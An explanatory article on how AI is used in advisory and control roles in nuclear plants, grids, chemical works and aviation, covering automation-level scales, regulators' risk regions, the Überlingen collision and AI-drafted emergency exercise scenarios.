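# Advisory and Control Roles for AI in Safety-Critical Industries, and Human Reliance on Its Outputs

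## How hazardous plants are controlled and where AI is used today

In safety-critical industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity grids and aviation, a failure can kill people or contaminate land for decades. Companies in these industries have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in an advisory role, where a person decides whether to act on the AI's output. In a control role, the output changes the state of the plant or vehicle without a person's decision. Conventional systems still mostly control the hazards. These systems are hardware or software that follows rules fixed in advance, and engineers can test them against those rules.

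A nuclear plant is a good place to see the arrangement, because its designers keep the layers of control unusually far apart.

### The layers of control in a nuclear plant

Most of the world's power reactors are pressurised water reactors. Pumps push hot water from the reactor through tall vessels called steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives a turbine. The water level in that separate supply has to stay within a set range. If it falls too low, the steam generators can no longer carry enough heat away from the reactor. If it rises too high, water carries over into the steam pipes and can wreck the turbine.

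Automatic process control holds the level steady. A sensor measures it, a controller subtracts the measurement from the desired value, and the difference (the error) determines how far the feedwater valve moves. In the usual design,

valve correction = K₁ × error + K₂ × (error added up over time)

where K₁ and K₂ are constants that engineers choose when they tune the equipment. With K₁ at 2, a level 3 percentage points too low opens the valve by 6 points straight away, and the second term goes on opening it until the error is gone. Sensor, controller and valve form a control loop, a term that also covers human operators whenever they act on the plant in real time. A plant runs a great many of these loops at once, and on an ordinary day nobody touches most of them.

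The protection system is separate from the control system and acts only when a measured value passes a set limit, by shutting the reactor down or starting emergency cooling. It largely uses its own sensors, wiring and power supplies. A common design measures each quantity four times and trips the reactor (shuts it down at once) when any two of the four readings pass the limit, so one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor block one. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and a trip cuts the current so that the rods drop in within a few seconds. If the feedwater valve jams shut, for example, the controller can't open it and the water level falls. When the level reaches the limit, the protection system trips the reactor and starts a separate set of pumps.

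Just after a reactor trips, its fuel still gives off 6 or 7 percent of its full-power heat, and the control-room operators have to keep it cool for days. They follow written procedures that list the readings to check, the order to check them in, and the action to take for each result. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, US plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms such as falling pressure, so that a crew could keep the core under water before working out what had broken.

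The last layer of protection is outside the plant. If the plant might release radioactive material, its staff classify the emergency and recommend protective actions, such as evacuation, sheltering or iodine tablets. In the United States, state and local governments then decide what to order. How well they do this depends heavily on how they and the plant prepared beforehand through scenarios, plans, training and exercises.

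### Defence in depth and common-cause failure

Defence in depth means using several independent barriers so that no single failure causes an accident. The standard example is Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open, the crew misread the plant's condition and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. The steel reactor vessel and the concrete containment building still held, and the average dose to people living nearby was smaller than that of a chest X-ray.

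The scheme's weak point is its assumption that the barriers are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent barriers at once. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Units 1 to 4 each had their own backup generators, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled all of them, along with much of the four units' electrical switchgear, and three cores melted.

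In an invented but plausible example, each of two generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If one failure in ten instead comes from something the generators share, such as a bad batch of fuel or a faulty maintenance instruction, both fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, roughly ten times as often. A third generator exposed to the same shared cause would hardly help.

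### Rules, trained models and language models

A level controller is automation, but few engineers today would call it AI. A person wrote its rule, and others can test the equipment against that rule. To build a machine-learning model, developers instead give an algorithm a large set of examples, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. The resulting "rule" is spread over thousands or millions of numbers that nobody wrote and that a reviewer cannot simply read.

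Some of these models are still predictable. EPRI Journal (2025), the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research body, describes a narrow model that screens inspection data for possible flaws in plant components. Developers trained it on field data from cancelled or decommissioned components, with artificial flaws added for variety. In field trials it flagged an average of around 3 percent of the data for a human analyst to examine, even though its developers had tuned it to err towards flagging. The model stops learning once it is in service, so it gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can therefore run it on components with known flaws and count what it misses. This count matters because any flaw the model misses is in the roughly 97 percent of the data that the analyst may never open.

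Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to predict. Developers train them on large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word. The model then builds its answer one fragment at a time, usually choosing with some randomness among the likelier candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. This process does not guarantee that a likely continuation is true, and a false statement is written as fluently as a correct one.

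The usual way to reduce fabrication by a language model is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a library of trusted documents, then passes the best matches to the model along with the question, so that the model can base its answer on those passages and cite them. This doesn't help if the search misses the relevant document or the model misstates a passage it was given.

### What US nuclear plants use in late 2026

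IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the report at length. An offer is easy to get, since the main product is open to any commercial plant that belongs to the industry bodies behind it, and the quoted passages don't include figures for how many staff use these tools or how often. According to those passages, the language models used in the industry "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

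Nuclear plants do use AI for paperwork. They document nearly everything they do to show that they comply with their licences. At Diablo Canyon in California, staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, or about the working time of seven or eight full-time employees, according to a plant manager in The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025). The plant installed a document-search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon after an agreement in November 2024. The manager compared the tool to a "copilot" and said it is not a "decision-maker".

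Atomic Canyon's newer product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), went on general release to US plants in August 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, sponsors the project, and EPRI manages it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, and the utility Constellation Energy contribute expertise (Austin, 2026, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*). World Nuclear News described NIVA's two parts in *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events at other plants by meaning and context, so a search doesn't have to match a record's exact wording. Both use retrieval models that learned nuclear vocabulary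 from more than 53 million pages of Nuclear Regulatory Commission data.

NIVA's error rate is hard to establish. Atomic Canyon (2026) stresses that answers cite the source records, so a careful reader can check them. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that field testing at Diablo Canyon had proved the AI could work through nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but the article gives no error rate and closely follows the company's account. Austin, who presented the project for EPRI at the regulator's AI symposium, was more cautious, and his slides carry a notice that every screenshot shows "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". Because plants across the country now use the same product, a gap in its library or a fault in its search could mislead engineers at many of them in the same way. This would resemble a common-cause failure, although the error would pass through people who could still notice it.

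The other large use of AI is sorting defect reports. Plant staff write a condition report for every problem they find, from a broken office chair to leaking or broken pipes, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Experienced employees then spend tens of hours reading the reports and judging which ones affect safety. Idaho National Laboratory built a machine-learning tool to help with this. EPRI expects automation to save labour, shorten delays and make the sorting more consistent. The start-up Nuclearn sells software for the same job and, according to IEEE Spectrum, claims more than 65 US partners for its products. *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI* (De Chant, 2025) reports that each operator sets how much of the work is automated and that the software returns uncertain cases to a person. Misfiling a report does not directly change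 how the plant runs, but it could delay the repair of a safety problem such as a leaking pipe.

Plants and government bodies also use language models to draft documents. In one trial, a Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in a day, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*.

AI tools are moving closer to operations, however. NIVA's third part, a troubleshooting assistant, will suggest possible causes when equipment fails and guide engineers through the technical questions step by step. Austin's March 2026 schedule listed it for the second quarter of the year, but in August Atomic Canyon still listed it as in development, with a pilot to follow later in the year. Nuclearn already sells a similar tool, Equipment AI, which it launched in July (Nuclearn, 2026). Equipment AI combines live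 sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose alarms in real time, and the company says that several plants are using it. It remains advisory because its output goes to people. But a tool that helps interpret live alarms is much closer to operations than a search engine for regulations, and IEEE Spectrum's phrase describes it rather poorly.

### Power grids and chemical works

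Grid operators' first uses of AI are much like the nuclear industry's. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, announced a pilot of Genie, a language-model tool from the software firm OATI, to analyse outage reports that its engineers otherwise read themselves. The automatic relays that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second do not use Genie.

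Much of the sales material in the process industries also describes AI as an adviser. GE Vernova's *Intelligence at Work* describes a hypothetical refinery where software reads two hundred pages of inspection reports in thirty seconds and identifies where to start, while inspectors and engineers make the decisions. But in one working chemical plant, AI has a control role. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, let an AI controller from the automation company Yokogawa run a distillation column for 35 days in 2022 and adopted it for regular use in 2023. The software developed its control strategy by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, and it sets valves that experienced staff previously adjusted by hand.

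So companies and regulators, not the technology itself, confine AI to advice, and some people in the nuclear field would like to loosen that limit. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) noted that Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia are planning to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* covered a US Department of Energy scientist's talk at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium, and its headline presented the talk as a case for replacing people in power plants. The companies selling to today's plants take the opposite position. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told the news outlet CalMatters in 2025, in an article published by The Markup, that there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". By October 2026 he expected people to stay in charge of operations for a very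 long time, citing regulation and risk, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum report.

Software that cannot move a valve cannot cause a meltdown by itself, but people sometimes move valves because of what they have just read on a screen. Limiting AI to advice may therefore not be enough to make its use safe. In *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, published in Communications of the ACM, Simay Akar, a senior member of the engineering society IEEE, listed over-reliance on poorly understood models among her worries, along with bad data and odd behaviour in extraordinary situations.

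## Where advice ends and control begins

An AI system has an advisory role if a person must make a decision before its output affects the plant, and a control role if not. An engineer can check this by tracing the output to the valve or switch it affects and looking for that decision along the way. The AI that runs the ENEOS distillation column sets the valves itself, so it has a control role. A tool that searches old event reports has an advisory role because its results affect the plant only if someone acts on them.

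This test covers only the last step. An engineer with a week to check a report and a shift supervisor with 90 seconds to accept a diagnosis both count as receiving advice. The test also leaves out whatever the software did earlier, such as choosing which readings the supervisor would see.

### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. If the water level in a steam generator is falling, someone has to read the level, work out whether the feedwater valve has jammed or the sensor has failed, choose between starting another pump and shutting the reactor down, and press the button. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In a control room, for example, instruments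 already do nearly all the reading, while the crew still does much of the interpreting.

For the decision stage there is a scale of ten levels, which goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The boundary between advice and control is in the middle:

- Level 4: the computer suggests one option.
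- Level 5: it carries out that option if the person approves.
- Level 6: it gives the person a limited time to veto the option, then carries it out.
- Level 7: it carries out the option and then informs the person.

Control begins at level 6. At levels 5 and 6, the same person may see the same suggestion on the same screen and have the same power to stop it, so a vendor can truthfully describe both systems as having a human in the loop. The levels differ only when that person does nothing, perhaps because they are on the phone or busy with another alarm. At level 5 the suggestion then stays on the screen, while at level 6 the machine acts on it without anyone having made a decision.

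Software can also take over most of a task without automating the decision stage. A system might collect the readings, discard the ones it rates as unimportant and name a single likely fault. The operator then chooses the response unaided, at level 1 of the scale, but bases that choice on information the software has filtered and interpreted.

The model is better at describing machines than at predicting how people will behave. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions don't match real-life observations. They want researchers to spend less time on constrained, artificial situations and more on the problems that designers of real control rooms face. The stages are still useful for specifying what a product does, which the word "advisory" often leaves vague.

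### The regulators' levels and regions

In its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists a shorter scale of five levels, which it calls "notional". At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 (insight), a machine assists people with decisions that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At level 2 (collaboration), algorithms make recommendations that could affect any of these, and a person vets and carries out each one. At level 3 (operation), algorithms make decisions and run equipment while people supervise. At level 4 (fully autonomous), algorithms make decisions and run equipment without relying on anyone to step in.

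The line between advice and control falls between levels 2 and 3. A person decides at both levels 1 and 2, which differ mainly in how much harm bad advice could do. The scale therefore measures both who decides and how high the stakes are. At higher levels, the NRC assumes that the stakes are high, so a reader who knows only the number can't separate the two.

The plan also separates automation from autonomy. A reactor protection system acts without human approval, but the NRC calls it automation because it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Nuclear engineers have trusted machines to shut reactors down for decades, so the worry about autonomous systems must come at least partly from their following rules that nobody wrote.

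In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It includes a chart with four regions, with the AI's autonomy on the horizontal axis and the significance of its failure on the vertical axis.

| | A person decides with the AI's help | The AI decides, with or without supervision |
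|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three, such as AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one, where plants may have more freedom to use AI | Region two, where people may have less time to correct a fault |

Regions three and four are the ones that matter for hazardous plants. In region three, someone can check the AI's output before anyone acts on it, but the check has to be thorough because a missed error could do serious damage. In region four, nobody can check the output within a reasonable time, even if checking is possible in principle. Safety then depends on the AI working properly or on sturdier equipment that can limit the damage when it doesn't.

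The document's chart and text separate regions three and four slightly differently. The chart sorts systems by who makes the decision, while the text calls time to verify "the key distinction". Both usually give the same result, because a machine that acts by itself tends to act quickly. But when a person makes the decision and has no time to check the advice, the chart puts the tool in region three and the text puts it in region four. The text is the better guide, since approving a recommendation without checking it doesn't make it any more likely to be right.

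The document sets no requirements and proposes no way to quantify the risk. But the NRC still presents it on its website as a set of guiding principles, on a page where "super intelligence" now mostly replaces the document's "artificial intelligence".

### Thirty minutes to decide, forty minutes to check

A hypothetical accident at a nuclear plant shows how an AI system can move from advice to control. Local officials have 30 minutes to decide whether to evacuate the towns downwind. If they take longer, people will still be on the roads when the radioactive material arrives. An AI tool recommends evacuating three districts and having residents of a fourth stay indoors.

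A radiation specialist needs 40 minutes to check this: 10 to get a fresh wind forecast, 20 to re-estimate the doses with conventional software, and 10 to compare the result with road conditions.

time to spare = time to decide − time to check = 30 − 40 = −10 minutes

The officials can follow the recommendation unchecked, ignore it, or decide too late. In each case a person makes the decision, so the tool remains advisory. But if they follow it, the safety of three districts depends on the AI being right, a situation the regulators call region four.

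With the same software, the officials would have 80 minutes left after a 40-minute check if the release were two hours away, and months if the recommendation were for a training exercise next spring. The region therefore depends on how and when the tool is used, so a supplier can't assign one to the product in advance. If the tool also revises its recommendation every 15 minutes as new readings come in, the officials can't finish a 40-minute check before the recommendation changes.

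The simplest remedy is to start checking before the recommendation arrives. If the specialist begins the independent dose estimate as soon as the accident starts, the comparison at the end might take 10 minutes, leaving 20 to spare. Another option is to check only the wind direction and the size of the release, which could reverse the recommendation. Somebody might confirm both in 15 minutes, but this check would miss errors elsewhere.

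The officials also need to know what happens if they do nothing. In this case, no order goes out and everyone stays at home, which could expose thousands of people to radiation. An unnecessary evacuation also does harm, especially to hospital patients and the very old. Planners, who have months to debate the question, can specify in a written plan which action applies if nobody confirms the AI's recommendation in time.

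Having time to check the machine's output only helps if people use it. The three regulators warn that some users may come to assume the machine is always right, "meaning human verification is effectively bypassed". If an official has an hour to check but signs after one minute, the towns are no safer than if the official had never had the hour.

### Where in the plant the output arrives

In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye starts from the plant rather than the software and asks which part of the control loop, if any, a given AI system belongs to. Bye works on the Halden project, an international research programme in Norway on people, technology and organisation in nuclear operations.

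The inner loop is ordinary process control, such as the controller that keeps a tank at a set level. Bye recalls a case from the chemical industry, presented at an NRC conference in 2024, in which engineers could not use a conventional controller for a tank and tested a trained model instead. He says it worked perfectly once trained. He thinks people might come to trust a similar controller in a nuclear plant if designers tightly limited its inputs and outputs so that they could test it for that one job. A separate safety system would have to deal with the consequences if it failed.

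That separate system is the plant's protection system, which Bye calls the safety loop. Its designers traditionally rely on diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods (mathematical proofs that software meets its specification). The nuclear industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital electronics in this loop, and Bye doesn't think it is ready for AI.

The full loop adds the operators in the control room and out in the plant. AI could filter their alarms, suggest a diagnosis or carry out some steps of a procedure. It could also bypass the control room and run equipment directly, with operators able to interrupt it. Offline functions, such as maintenance planning, design and the review of past events, are outside the loop. Their users are mostly engineers who aren't responsible for minute-to-minute monitoring and have more time to think through what an output implies.

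Bye's map draws a different distinction from the one between advice and control, and bad advice in the full loop can do more damage than bad control in the inner loop. An AI level controller in the inner loop has a control role, but a separate protection system can catch its mistakes. A diagnosis tool in the full loop only advises the control room operators, but they have the authority to undo the protection system's actions, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

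Bye's paper also includes an easy case of advice. To write quickly, he gave his abstract to the chatbot Copilot and asked for a full paper. The draft concluded that AI redefines the boundaries of plant operation. Bye thinks engineers must define the boundaries first and then set requirements that match the risk in each, so he discarded the whole draft. He had time to read it and already knew the subject. He was also free to reject it, and doing so harmed no one. In a hazardous plant, any of these conditions may be absent, and what makes a case hard depends on which one is missing.

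### An alarm filter that hides information

When something goes wrong at a large plant, alarms can come in faster than anyone can read them, so operators often look for a pattern instead of reading each one. Bye suggests that even a language model might help, as a supplement to the crew's own analysis.

It matters a great deal whether the crew can still do that analysis. One kind of alarm filter moves the important alarms to the top of the list and greys out the rest but keeps them on the screen. Another kind removes the alarms it rates as unimportant. Parasuraman and colleagues draw a similar distinction between highlighting, which keeps the raw data visible, and filtering, which may not. Both kinds are advisory because their output goes to a person, but an operator can't reject advice about an alarm she never saw.

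Bye mentions that AI engineers may talk of answers that are correct 94 percent of the time, which is good enough for some purposes. An alarm filter with that accuracy would misjudge about 12 alarms out of 200. If the crew can open the full list, or if separate gauges show the same quantities, they have some chance of finding the misjudged alarms that matter. If they have only the filtered screen, the software has made all 200 decisions by itself, about 12 of them wrongly. When it wrongly hides an alarm, nobody is likely to act on it.

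Operators have good reason to trust their current instruments. As the three regulators point out, the instruments are reliable and predictable, and operators can usually spot a faulty one by comparing it with another. If an alarm has disappeared, however, they have nothing to compare.

The alarm filter can't stop the separate protection system from tripping the reactor, but the crew relies mainly on screens to cool the fuel afterwards. A filter that removes alarms, with no independent display beside it, should therefore face tests close to those for control equipment, even though it doesn't operate any valves. The tests can be less strict for a filter that only reorders the list.

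### A maintenance adviser that causes reactor trips

The three regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and identifies tasks the plant could do less often. The tool could affect reactor safety, even though it looks like a region one case because the turbine isn't a safety system. Less maintenance could mean more false turbine trips, where the turbine shuts down unnecessarily, and a turbine trip can trip the reactor. Each reactor trip is a demand on the safety systems, and the regulators treat avoiding undue stress on these systems as a key principle.

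The arithmetic is simple:

failures of protection per year = reactor trips per year × chance of failure at each trip

Suppose (these figures are invented) that a reactor trips once every two years and that its protection system fails once in 100,000 trips. The protection system would then fail when needed about once in 200,000 years. If the maintenance cuts raise the rate to two trips a year, the system would fail about once in 50,000 years. The AI would have made such a failure four times as likely, even though it has no connection to the protection system.

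Engineers can spend weeks on each proposed maintenance cut and are free to reject it. If nobody approves it, the old schedule continues, which is about as safe as a default can be. But the engineers lack information that would reveal a mistake. Each cut may look harmless by itself, and the harm only appears later in the trip statistics. A plant that used to trip once every two years may need a year or more of bad results before anyone is sure that the cause isn't bad luck.

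An engineer who only looks at turbine records will probably miss this. The check has to include an estimate of how each cut affects the rate of reactor trips, preferably from a model that doesn't share the AI's data. Tasks also have to stay on the schedule by default unless staff approve cutting them. If the plant later lets the software write the schedule directly and shows staff only the remaining tasks, they won't see a dropped task any more than they would see a hidden alarm, and the cut will go through unless they act.

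Bye makes the same connection between offline work and online safety. Human reliability specialists have long studied faults that maintenance staff leave in equipment and that stay hidden until someone needs the equipment. He notes that many analysts are discussing whether such faults will become more dominant, partly because designers may use AI models whose assumptions prove wrong.

### Collision-avoidance advisories and the Überlingen accident

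Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which picks up transponder signals from nearby aircraft. TCAS follows fixed rules and is not AI. If another aircraft comes too close, it issues a traffic advisory, alerting the crew to look out and be ready. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the equipment, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves, so TCAS has an advisory role.

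On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing courses at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what happened from flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
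|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 43 | The air traffic controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second, TCAS issues "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing. The Boeing crew obeys. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
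| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then reports traffic to the Tupolev's right. The Boeing is to its left. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports to Zurich that it is descending because of TCAS. |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev. The copilot says again that it says "climb". |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board die. |

The copilot who twice mentioned the advisory was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official function on that flight.

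The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew followed his instruction even after TCAS advised the opposite. It also blamed the air navigation company, which had for years tolerated controllers working alone at quiet times of night, and the rules on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under a German notice from 2000, pilots should follow resolution advisories unless they could see the other aircraft and judged that no change of course was necessary, and a pilot who decided against an advisory should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Under the US aviation authority's 2001 guidance, a crew that didn't respond to an advisory in effect took responsibility for the safety of the flight. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that ambiguity in the international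 rules had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the required procedures differently.

The Boeing pilots had practised reacting to a simulated TCAS in a simulator, whereas the Tupolev operator's training programme consisted of 40 hours of theory and 8 hours of practical work on board an aircraft on the ground.

The Boeing and the Tupolev had each descended about 1,100 feet when they collided. If the Boeing crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level while the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller, the aircraft would have passed roughly that far apart. They would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. But only the Boeing crew followed its advisory, and each advisory was safe only if the other crew followed theirs. Freedom to refuse normally protects people from bad advice, but here one crew's refusal made the other crew's advisory dangerous to follow.

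The International Civil Aviation Organization later tightened its rules to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots have well under a minute to respond, little independent information at night, and almost no right to refuse, and they may collide if they do nothing. TCAS is advisory only in the sense that a pilot carries out its instructions, and on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can now fly the manoeuvre instead. By definition, this changes the system's role from advisory to control, but it changes very little about how much say the pilot has.

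Requiring pilots to obey TCAS is defensible because engineers can test its fixed rules against huge numbers of simulated encounters. An AI system that users had to obey would need evidence of the same quality, even if its supplier called it advisory.

### Offline analysis that reaches the control room

Bye quotes a description of language-model searches through past events as "search on steroids". He sees no regulatory concern while the users are engineers looking for ways to improve the plant. That view is slightly too lenient, because offline maintenance advice can also affect safety. He does see a concern if a plant connects the search to a system that advises operators in real time, or uses it in an online expert centre, where specialists take actions that directly change the state of the plant. In either case he would treat the tool like any other advisory system inside the control loop.

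Suppose an engineer asks such a tool which past events resemble a series of pump failures. It returns five reports and a summary that attributes the failures to a worn bearing. She spends an hour reading the reports and finds that two are about a different kind of pump. Two days later, a pump starts to vibrate at night. The shift supervisor asks the same question and gets the same reports and summary, but has only four minutes to decide whether to switch pumps.

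The software and its answer are the same on both days, but the supervisor can't read the reports. The pump's vibration and temperature gauges do give him some independent information. He can reject the summary, although he may have to explain himself if the bearing was worn. If he does nothing, the pump keeps running until it fails or its protective switch stops it. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the pump cools.

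People can start using an AI tool in the control room without anyone approving the change. A supervisor can open it on a control-room computer, or phone an engineer who reads out its answer. The three regulators recommend thoroughly describing what an AI system is for, which jobs belong to people, how they interact with it and whether they can intervene. That description goes out of date as soon as a different group starts using the tool for faster decisions.

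US plants that use Nuclearn's Equipment AI to help diagnose live alarms are already close to the point where advice becomes control. A plant that has approved a search tool for desk work would have to assess it again, with control-room staff and realistic time limits, before its operators could safely rely on it during an alarm.

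## Writing scenarios and emergency plans with AI

Writing exercise scenarios and emergency plans is among the safest work to give an AI adviser, because people have weeks or months to check the result before anyone depends on it. But an error in a plan can go unnoticed for decades, much longer than one in an evacuation order, which causes visible trouble within hours.

### The parts of an exercise scenario

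In a tabletop exercise, people sit in a room and talk through what they would do in an emergency. In a simulator exercise, a control-room crew works at a replica of its own panels while a computer calculates how the plant responds. Both need a scenario with four parts:

- an initiating event, such as a pipe that breaks at 9:00
- a sequence of further failures, such as a backup pump that doesn't start and a valve that sticks open at 9:40
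- timed messages to the players, which exercise designers call injects
- criteria for judging what the players do

In the cybersecurity exercise software that *From Paper to Platform* (2024) describes, some injects go out at a fixed time, such as 20 minutes into the exercise. Others depend on whether a team has reached a milestone, a true/false condition such as "the team has warned the county". Teams can reach the milestones in any order, and there is rarely a single correct solution. On the platform in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026), simulated colleagues and officials email the players questions that they have to answer while the incident is still developing. The software logs what the players do, so an instructor can see which milestones each team has reached.

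Milestones are easy to count, but they are crude. "Warned the county" is true even if the warning gave the wrong wind direction.

The four parts must also agree with each other. If the valve sticks at 9:50 instead of 9:40, every later message and deadline may have to move. Software can help keep the parts consistent. *AiCEF* (2022), an early AI framework for writing cybersecurity exercises, keeps the events, the injects and the players' expected actions in one linked structure.

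### What an emergency plan has to contain

For large US reactors, federal rules set sixteen standards for the emergency plans of the plant and surrounding governments. The plans must specify who is responsible for each job, how staff classify the emergency, how officials will warn the public, how specialists will assess a release, and which protective actions apply within about ten miles. They must also cover training, exercises, and medical care for contaminated casualties.

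Some of the text in scenarios and emergency plans is much the same at every plant, and a language model can draft it from examples. The rest depends on local facts, such as phone numbers, road capacities, how many care-home residents can't sit up in a bus, and how many of the county's buses have a driver on a Sunday. A model can't learn these facts from other counties' plans, and if nobody supplies them, it may make up plausible ones.

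Staffing and infrastructure can affect whether an evacuation saves lives. *A survey on artificial intelligence in nuclear emergency preparedness and response* (2025) cites reports that critically ill patients died during the evacuation around Fukushima Daiichi because of staff shortages and disrupted infrastructure.

### From an instructor's request to a simulator run

To build a simulator scenario, an instructor picks malfunctions from the simulator's library and sets the size and start time of each. In August 2026 Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, which makes simulators for nuclear plants, announced that GSE would add Nuclearn's AI to its products so that instructors could write scenarios in natural language. The companies say the AI would also summarise how a crew performed, build quizzes around each trainee's results and explain the plant's physics during training. Their announcement contains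 no test results or explanation of how an instructor's description would be turned into a list of malfunctions.

A tool of this kind would probably work in four steps. The numbers here are invented.

1. The instructor asks for a steam generator leak that slowly gets worse, with a backup pump that fails when the crew needs it.
2. The language model turns the request into entries from the simulator's library. The leak starts 5 minutes in and grows from 0.5 to 10 kilograms per second over 20 minutes, and the pump fails the first time anyone tries to start it. The model also drafts the injects and the criteria.
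3. The simulator runs the scenario without a crew and calculates the pressures, the water levels and the time of each alarm.
4. An experienced instructor compares the draft with these results, corrects it, and tries it out with colleagues before any crew sees it.

The second step is the hardest to trust. *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (2025) proposes a similar tool for training power-grid operators, and it lists translating spoken or typed commands into simulator actions as a technical challenge. "Slowly gets worse" doesn't include a number, so the model has to choose one, which may determine whether the crew has five minutes or an hour. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the model to malfunctions in the library, within set ranges, and having conventional software reject everything else. The instructor should also see the numbers, not just a summary in words.

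GSE's chief executive, Ravi Khanna, said training must remain "validated, repeatable, traceable". A language model can give different answers to the same request, but this mostly doesn't stop training from meeting that standard, because the model is not used after the instructor approves the list of malfunctions. The simulator then runs a saved file, so every crew gets the same scenario.

Nuclearn also announced plans to use simulator data to build new tools for its platform, including decision support for operators. A good record in scenario writing would be weak evidence that operators could safely rely on such a tool, because they have far less time than instructors to reject a bad answer.

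### A generated scenario that cannot happen

Suppose an instructor asks for a feedwater problem that gives the crew half an hour to find the cause before the reactor trips. The language model produces this draft:

| Minutes | Draft scenario |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feedwater supply to a steam generator stops. |
| 10 | Inject: a field operator reports a strange noise near the pumps. |
| 20 | Inject: the grid operator asks the plant to stay at full power. |
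| 30 | The water level reaches the limit and the reactor trips. |

The draft reads well, and each event could happen at a real plant, but the timing is impossible. Suppose the steam generator boils off 500 kilograms of water per second at full power and holds 20,000 kilograms above the level at which the reactor trips. These figures are invented but realistic.

time to trip = water above the limit ÷ (steam out − feedwater in) = 20,000 ÷ (500 − 0) = 40 seconds

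The simulator run exposes the error immediately. The reactor trips 40 seconds in, so both messages arrive after it has shut down. The grid operator's request that the crew keep the reactor at full power comes 19 minutes after it stopped.

For the trip to take 30 minutes, the steam generator has to lose only about 11 kilograms per second more than it receives. The instructor therefore asks for a 2 percent loss of feedwater, but nothing happens in the second run because the automatic level controller opens the feedwater valve slightly further and makes up the difference. The scenario works only if the valve also sticks, so that the controller can't correct the flow. An instructor without the experience to know this would learn it from the simulator.

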